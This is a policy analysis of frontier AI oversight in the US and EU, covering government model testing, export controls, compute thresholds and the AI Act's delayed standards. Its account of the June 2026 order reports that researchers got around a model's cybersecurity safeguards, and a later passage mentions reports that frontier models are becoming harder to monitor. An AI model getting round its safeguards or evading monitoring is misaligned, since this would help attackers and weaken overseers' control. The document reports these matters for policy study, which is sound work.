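The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outsider has the access or standing to catch it. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models as third parties, while cleared government officials make the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since outsiders can't currently tell why one company gets early access and its competitor doesn't.

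Those centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI, and they don't depend on developers for money. But they do depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would check, than of the companies. The NSA also has an interest of its own, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones and could use a model that is very good at hacking. An outside check would be worth the extra weeks it might take, though they would have to fit into a 30-day window.

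The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. If the NSA published them, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services could learn which kinds of attack the agency considers most serious. NIST's face recognition test shows that an agency can protect the questions and still publish the method and the scores. Rules on who takes part, how long the government keeps a model and who gets early access contain no test questions. The White House has acknowledged that some of the withheld material is unclassified.

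Secrecy also puts some developers at a greater disadvantage than others. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from both left and right wants the text published. A large company that has read the framework can plan a release around it, while a small one may not learn that its model is covered until it asks. If the answer comes too late, a developer that has released open weights cannot take them back.

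Some critics fear that CAISI's move towards the White House could let officials soften or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president would bring it prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce was the reason for the move.

Some evidence supports the second argument. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order against the company, yet the results seem to have had little effect on the decision. The centre's distance from the White House did not give its evidence much weight. But the halt in publishing came from the same offices that would now supervise the centre's senior staff, and findings that only those offices can read are hard for anyone else to check. OpenAI, whose products CAISI tests, has called for the centre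 to have more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation.

CAISI's position is weak partly because a commerce secretary can rename it or change its duties without asking Congress. Several bills would establish it in law, making it more secure, but they would not by themselves determine whether it could publish its findings.

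## Export controls: how Commerce set limits on AI models, and on what evidence

CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also part of the Commerce Department, can cut off foreign access to one. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. Between 2024 and 2026, Commerce took up limits or reporting requirements for AI models four times, but there is little public evidence that BIS relied on the department's own scientists and analysts.

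### NTIA's advice on open weights

Executive Order 14110 required Commerce to study models whose weights anyone can download and to advise the president on whether to regulate them. NTIA, which carried out the study, asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out in July and is based largely on that feedback.

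NTIA explained that a developer who releases a model's weights gives up control of it. Anyone can retrain the model for a new purpose and strip out its safeguards. The developer can't see how people use it and can't take it back. People can also run it on their own computers, which lets a hospital keep patient records private but also hides misuse.

To judge these dangers, NTIA counted only "marginal risk", the risk that open weights add beyond that from closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and existing open models. For example, if a new open model writes convincing phishing emails but last year's open model writes them equally well, restricting the new one doesn't reduce the risk of phishing. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

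In 2024, NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It was uncertain how much models added to the risk of hacking, but thought the near-term increase might be greatest for phishing and similar deception. Most of the research covered models that developers had already released, so it offered little guidance about future ones.

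NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time", but should collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. It also advised the government to standardise testing and, where it had the authority, to require audits. Finally, it recommended measuring how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, because the abilities of today's closed models give early warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

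NTIA itself pointed out the weakness in this advice, which is that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after release, when nobody can recall the weights. Monitoring helps only if officials act on risks seen in closed models before open models catch up. In 2026, CAISI measured this lag at about six months for GLM-5.2, but a Beijing company had released that model, and Commerce cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own weights.

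### The proposal to make developers report

On September 11, two months after NTIA's report, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have collected some of this evidence. A company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a very large training run, planned one within six months, or was acquiring a very large computing cluster. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them.

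The questions would have covered the security of the training process, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming. BIS was interested in tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. It did not propose a standard that models had to meet, so a developer with alarming results could have complied by reporting them. BIS would have kept the answers confidential, whereas NIST publishes its face recognition scores.

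BIS took its legal authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. BIS had already used the act in January 2024 to send AI developers a compulsory survey. The law concerns industrial capacity, but BIS justified asking about safety by arguing that makers of weapons and security software would need dependable AI models, so the government had to know how developers tested them.

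BIS offered little scientific evidence for the proposal. It cited company web pages about military uses of AI and a count of large models by Epoch AI, a research group. It cited nothing from NIST or NTIA, although CAISI had signed its first testing agreements the month before. But BIS was asking only for information, which takes less evidence to justify than a restriction. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork.

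Comments closed on October 11, 2024. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule.

### What 10^26 operations means

The reporting threshold for a training run was 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. The total includes initial training and later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its answers.

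Engineers can estimate the total from the number of weights in a model and the amount of text it reads during training, which is measured in small pieces called tokens. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weight takes about four more operations, making about six in all. A model with 400 billion weights that reads 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly a third of the threshold.

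BIS's threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs use only part of the theoretical speed, so a month or more would be realistic.

The threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which gave no reason for it and directed Commerce to update it over time. BIS adopted it unchanged. In September 2024 BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so it was meant for the next generation of models. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which BIS planned to handle in a separate survey.

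A compute threshold has advantages for a regulator. A company can work out before training starts whether the rule will apply, and nobody has to test the model or agree on what counts as dangerous. BIS later called the amount of computing a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The law firm expected BIS to raise the threshold over time, since larger training runs would bring more companies under the rule.

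A fixed computing threshold can also miss capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on December 4, 2026, chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Better methods had let it get more ability out of each operation. If developers could reach the same ability each year with a third of the previous year's computing, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it.

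If BIS had completed its reporting rule and kept the same compute threshold, most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs would not have triggered a notice, though the owners of the largest clusters would still have had to report. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which companies are above a compute threshold. This is an argument for compulsory reporting, even if the threshold needs regular revision. California's SB 53 still uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

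### The weights rule of January 2025

BIS used the same computing threshold for its first export control on AI models. On January 13, 2025, a week before the change of president, it issued a rule mainly about advanced chips that also covered model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the controls would apply to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies would need a licence to send these models' weights to most countries.

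Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could store weights abroad without a licence if they met security conditions and kept the weights out of countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would normally refuse licences for other exports of weights outside the allied group. The rule also covered some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce that part, or that foreign developers would know about it.

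BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, however much computing had gone into it. The second exemption resembled NTIA's marginal-risk test, since restricting a model does little good when anyone can download a better one. It also corrected one fault of a fixed computing threshold, because it would grow as open models improved. But the rule would still miss powerful models trained with computing below the threshold.

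Some of the evidence for the danger came from security agencies. In the opening of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of February 2024 and Homeland Security's April 2024 report on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Both documents supported the claim that AI could lower the barriers to making such weapons, but neither established that the danger begins at 10^26 operations. Homeland Security's weapons office had also not asked for new regulation.

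BIS issued the document as an interim final rule, which took legal effect at once while the public could still comment, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The licence requirement for weights therefore never came into practical use. BIS objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend the many countries outside the favoured group, but it presented no new finding about what the models could do. When Commerce next restricted a model, it used a letter to one company.

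### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
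| June 18 | Four members of the House ask Commerce for its legal basis and evidence |
| June 26 | Commerce lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

In the June 12 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. He did cite laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

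The order reached foreigners inside the United States because of a long-standing rule on "deemed exports". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague from another country, the law treats it as an export to that country. Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. The company shut out American users too, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in and reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

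The government's reasons became public through officials' remarks and press reports. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could do this, so could foreign adversaries, CyberScoop reported. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", used only after the administration had pleaded with the company for hours to cooperate.

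### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed its basis the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling every model with this kind of weakness would stop new releases across the industry. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process based on technical facts.

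Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. This is the marginal-risk argument that NTIA set out in 2024, that removing one model protects nobody from something every model on the market can do.

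Anthropic chose the tests and had billions of dollars at stake in getting its product back, so its word alone isn't enough. But more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that such information helps defenders far more than attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The government has published nothing that would let outsiders test the opposite view. It described the source only as a "highly credible trusted partner", as quoted in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

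### CAISI's part in the decision

No public account of the June 12 order mentions a CAISI finding as a reason for it. Transformer reported that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the order, with little effect on the decision. The only CAISI judgement to become public did so through Anthropic, which wrote on June 30 that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

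If the company's summary is fair, Commerce's own scientists at CAISI thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness led Commerce to act. The two positions are compatible, since strong safeguards may still have a flaw, and officials may find even one flaw unacceptable when the model is exceptionally good at hacking. But CAISI has not published its tests, so the public knows CAISI's opinion only from the company it was testing.

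Four House members, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, put 12 questions to Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order and the names of those who had prepared them. They also asked whether Commerce had measured other models, including open-weight ones, by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They requested answers by June 26, but Commerce does not appear to have published any.

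### The legal basis

The members understood that Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, notifying a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product. BIS has used such letters for chips, including Nvidia's, but according to a law firm's analysis (Mondaq, 2026), this is the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. The regulation the members cited concerns technology at risk of reaching foreign military intelligence services, and they asked what facts showed that risk here.

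A second legal question is whether using a chatbot involves an export. When someone in Canada asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border. The 2025 rule had controlled the weights. Khawam (2026) discusses the legal basis for treating access to a hosted model as an export in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued, according to Mondaq.

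Challengers start at a disadvantage because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from notice-and-comment rulemaking and the usual court review. But Congress also set up a separate process, with public notice, for identifying emerging technologies to control. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process.

### How Anthropic got its models back

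Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he allowed Mythos 5 to go to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that controlled technology reaches the wrong people. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him. BIS has not published that evaluation either.

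In return, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. According to other accounts, it also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic announced further commitments, including giving the government early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assigning staff to work beside government testers, and providing computing power for government research.

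The company also trained a new filter with the government's help. It reports that the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Customers were already complaining that the old safeguards were too broad.

Lutnick and Anthropic had produced something like a regulation for one company, with conditions, technical changes and a penalty, since Lutnick could bring the controls back. It had no published text that another developer could follow. OpenAI had to negotiate its own arrangement that month, and it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

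### Speed and procedure

Officials had good reasons to want a power that works in hours. Notice-and-comment rulemaking would have been too slow for a weakness that attackers might copy that weekend. After Executive Order 14110, BIS had taken more than ten months just to propose a rule on reporting. NTIA had warned that the evidence for a restriction might arise only after a model's release, which suggests that the government needs some way to act at that stage. An emergency order also suits a closed model, because the company can switch it off and back on, while nobody can withdraw open weights. A detailed public explanation on June 12 could have taught attackers the technique.

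The Atlantic Council, a think tank, objects that Commerce acted under criteria the public has never seen, so other developers cannot tell what would get their own products suspended. It also considers export controls the wrong tool because they normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order cut off all foreigners from an entire commercial service at once. Pentagon officials had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months earlier, after the dispute over military uses of Claude. Without published criteria, Commerce cannot easily show that this dispute played no part in its decision.

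Four days before the June 12 letter, Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published in Just Security, that Executive Order 14409 relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The objection applies more strongly to the letter, since the executive order at least appeared in the Federal Register and left participation voluntary.

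Urgency explains the short deadline much better than it explains the silence afterwards. By June 30 Anthropic had blocked the technique, and a summary of the evidence would have given attackers little help. Commerce could also have published its criteria in advance without mentioning any particular weakness. The Atlantic Council wants the criteria to define which abilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.

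It also proposes that BIS should restrict a model only on a written finding from CAISI. For emergency orders against widely used products, it recommends that Congress require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, which would go to congressional committees within 48 hours. Such orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so an expiry date would not have affected them. A written finding would have made a difference, because someone would have had to compare Fable 5 with other models and sign the result.

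CNAS suggests that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to reproduce reported weaknesses, test them on other companies' models and grade their severity, so that the government's response matches the danger. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its first criterion is how much a weakness adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools. Companies would be using that scale to grade weaknesses in their own products, which is a reason for a government body to do the grading.

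CAISI would need more staff for this work, and a test that takes several days is too slow for the worst emergencies. Congress could let BIS act first and require CAISI's finding within a week. The time CAISI took to test Kimi K3 suggests this is possible. The Atlantic Council sees a harder problem in that developers show CAISI their unreleased models voluntarily, and they may stop if what they disclose can lead to an order from BIS. The Council therefore recommends review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer.

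## The European Union: legal duties enacted before the technical standards

In the United States, NIST and CAISI have tested AI for years while most companies have had no duty to act on the results. The European Union started with legal duties. Its Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, imposed them on developers and left much of the technical detail to unfinished standards. The standards came late, and in July 2026 lawmakers postponed the duties that depended on them.

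### What the act leaves to engineers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, agreed on a final text that entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its rules apply in stages. The act bans some practices, including the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet to build face recognition databases. Clearview built its database in a similar way.

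Outside the rules for general-purpose models, the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit or marking exams. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Developers must manage the risks, check their training data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

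The online lender whose model would refuse 60 good borrowers in one group and 110 in another would face a clearer duty in Europe than in Texas. The model's developer would have to look for such biases and take steps against them. But no article of the act specifies how to measure the gap or how large it may be. Lawmakers expected harmonised standards to supply at least the methods for measuring it.

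A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards institutes, to write the standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard against the act and, if it matches, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

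That reference creates a presumption of conformity. Authorities must treat a company that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method meets those requirements. American incorporation by reference, by contrast, makes the outside document compulsory.

Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, gain more from a harmonised standard than developers of the other listed high-risk systems, such as credit scoring. Biometric developers may check their own compliance if they apply such a standard in full; otherwise, they must submit to an outside assessor. Developers of the other listed systems check themselves either way.

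### How the standards ran late

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. Meeting it would have given companies about 15 months to apply the standards before the first high-risk duties began in August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission renewed the request with a deadline of August 2025, which they also missed, according to *AI Act* (2025), an overview from the European Parliament's research service.

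The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith gives several reasons for the delay. The standards are complex, and the bodies writing them have limited resources. JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and it works by consensus. Parts of the act also have no counterpart in existing international work.

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, pointed to the same gap in 2024. Existing international standards mostly help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee therefore could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that Texas companies can use for their legal defence.

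In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the package exceptional. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the separate formal vote. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned of serious unintended consequences and a loss of consensus.

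The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI development under control, and applies to every sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's decision to publish its reference to the standard took effect on October 14, nearly 18 months after the original deadline for the full set of standards.

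*Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the act's duty to run a quality management system. A supplier of lending software that follows the standard can therefore show that its procedures are sound. The standard gives no presumption about training data, model accuracy or human oversight, which have more to do with whether borrowers get a fair decision. Standards on those subjects were still in development in October.

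### Who sits on the committee

A standard with this legal effect functions partly as legislation. In March 2024 the EU's highest court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and it therefore struck down the Commission's refusal to give the public free access to several toy safety standards.

The drafting of the AI standards is less open. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the public could not find out who belonged to JTC 21, which interests they represented or what the minutes recorded. The complainant also argued that big technology companies dominated the committee. On November 27, 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

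Companies' engineers know how the systems work, so a committee without them would write poor standards. But outsiders who cannot see the membership list cannot tell whether these engineers outnumber the other members. American policy on consensus standards calls for a balance of interests so that no one group dominates.

### How the omnibus moved the dates

The Commission also missed a deadline in early 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and industry groups used the delay to press for more time. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that companies deserved "the same breathing room" that policymakers had given themselves (IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (2026)). The act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards were missing, but it did not produce these in time either.

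In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties through the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the proposal was "not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The duties would begin 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products (CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*).

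The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. They disagreed mainly over products that already have their own safety laws. Germany led a group of governments that wanted to take several kinds of product out of the act's direct reach, and talks broke down over this on April 28, 2026. On May 7, after a nine-hour session, the negotiators agreed to take out only machinery (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval on June 29 (Pala, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, 2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

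| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those developers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and disclosing deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on sale |
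| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Everything in the table except the last two rows therefore applied by early December 2026. Those two rows contain the postponed duties, for which the Commission had requested standards.

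The new dates give companies the longest delay in the Commission's proposal, but the dates are now fixed. Under the proposal, slow work on the standards would have postponed the duties, which would have rewarded any company on the standards committee that preferred to wait. Now, if a standard is late, the duties still apply and companies have less help in meeting them.

The omnibus also kept and clarified an exemption for older systems. The act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A lender could buy a scoring model in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without having to meet the act's high-risk duties. Older systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

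Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that the changes are more cosmetic than real, that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The omnibus did reduce some demands, for instance by softening the duty to train staff in AI and simplifying registration. But it left the basic requirements for high-risk systems in place, so the committee still has to work out how to measure them.

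### General-purpose models: a code in place of a standard

The EU moved faster on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. All developers of these models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

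The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that BIS proposed in 2024. The American reporting rule would not have covered the example model with 400 billion weights, which needed about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, but the European duties would. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it is comparably capable, which partly corrects the weakness of a fixed computing threshold.

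By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models. The act provided for a code of practice to fill the gap, and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, appointed independent experts to write it. They produced several drafts with comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The code was published on July 10, 2025, some ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began.

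The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes down in advance how it will judge and limit risks, tests each model for dangers such as loss of human control and help with weapons or hacking, and sends the AI Office a report when it releases the model. It usually has to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

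Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means. The code carries less legal weight than a standard. Signatories may rely on it to show compliance, but the omnibus states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

A handful of experts wrote the code in less than a year, while standards committees produced one standard in three years. The experts had an easier job because they had far fewer companies to consider, could settle disagreements without a vote of national institutes, and could leave parts of the code vague. In October 2026 the Commission was still publishing advice on what parts of it mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It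 separates four tasks (oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance) and turns them into a checklist, drawing on other industries where failures can kill people.

### The Commission's powers and its scientists

The AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to order changes to a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI, by contrast, can test an unreleased model only with the developer's consent.

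A scientific panel of independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, advises the AI Office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can then place the model under the heavier duties. The Joint Research Centre, which has no binding authority, helps the office with methods for evaluating and classifying models. The centre's role resembles that of a NIST laboratory, but it belongs to the institution that enforces the rules, so its findings reach the enforcer more directly and are less independent of it.

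The 2024 act already let the AI Office supervise products built on a general-purpose model when the same company made both the model and the product. The omnibus extended this to cases where the two makers are separate companies in the same group, and it set out the office's powers in more detail. For those products, the office can accept a company's promises and make them binding. It must publish each such decision, including the company's name and the decision's main content. The American settlement of June 2026 also rested on a company's promises, but Commerce never published a comparable decision.

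According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission began by asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Uuk, whose newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, also describes an open letter from three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check these, for example on the computing power a company used or its evaluation results. The Pentagon had the same problem when its suppliers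 scored their own compliance with SP 800-171. The AI Office has the legal power to check, but it is unclear whether it has enough specialists. The omnibus requires the Commission to give the office adequate staff but leaves the number to later budgets.

### Does evidence or regulation come first?

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 co-authors, argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help to produce it. The paper does not ask governments to wait until the evidence is complete. Its proposals include encouraging tests before release, making large developers disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

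In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell respond to earlier calls of this kind, citing a 2024 proposal from Bommasani's group and an essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz entitled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". They accept that evidence is indispensable but object to requiring strong evidence before any action. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to postpone regulation. They also argue that a high standard of proof makes it easier to act on harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, and that AI companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to disclose.

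Casper and his co-authors therefore argue that governments need good evidence of harm before they limit what a company may build or sell. They need much less evidence to make a company register its models, document them, admit auditors or report incidents, because the purpose of these rules is to find out whether there is harm. The paper lists 15 aims of this second kind for governments. Bommasani's group wants several of the same measures, so the two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly over who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is incomplete.

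The high-risk part of the AI Act supports the case for gathering evidence before writing rules. Lawmakers required accuracy, fair data and human oversight before engineers had agreed how to measure them across such different products. A legal deadline got the committee started but did not supply the missing methods. According to the omnibus, late standards and late national authorities made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The protections that lawmakers promised in 2024 to people applying for jobs and loans were delayed by 16 months.

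The same episode also supports the warning about delay. The missing standards gave industry its best argument for postponement, as missing studies had for tobacco companies, although nothing in the public record shows that companies slowed the committee on purpose. Smith's explanations can account for most of the lateness.

The rules for general-purpose models are better evidence for Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's argument. They mostly require developers to test, document and report, and they took effect on the original date with no harmonised standard in place. They allow the Commission to demand answers about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is too early to tell whether those answers will be honest or complete, or whether the duties have made any model safer.

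The EU's experience suggests that the kind of duty a law imposes matters more than whether the law comes before the technical standards. A company can report its test results before anyone agrees on a passing score, and regulators can compare the reports and learn from them. But a duty to be accurate or fair enough is hard to obey or enforce until someone decides how to measure accuracy or fairness. The EU postponed all the high-risk rules, though it could have started with record-keeping and incident reports and added the rest as the standards arrived.

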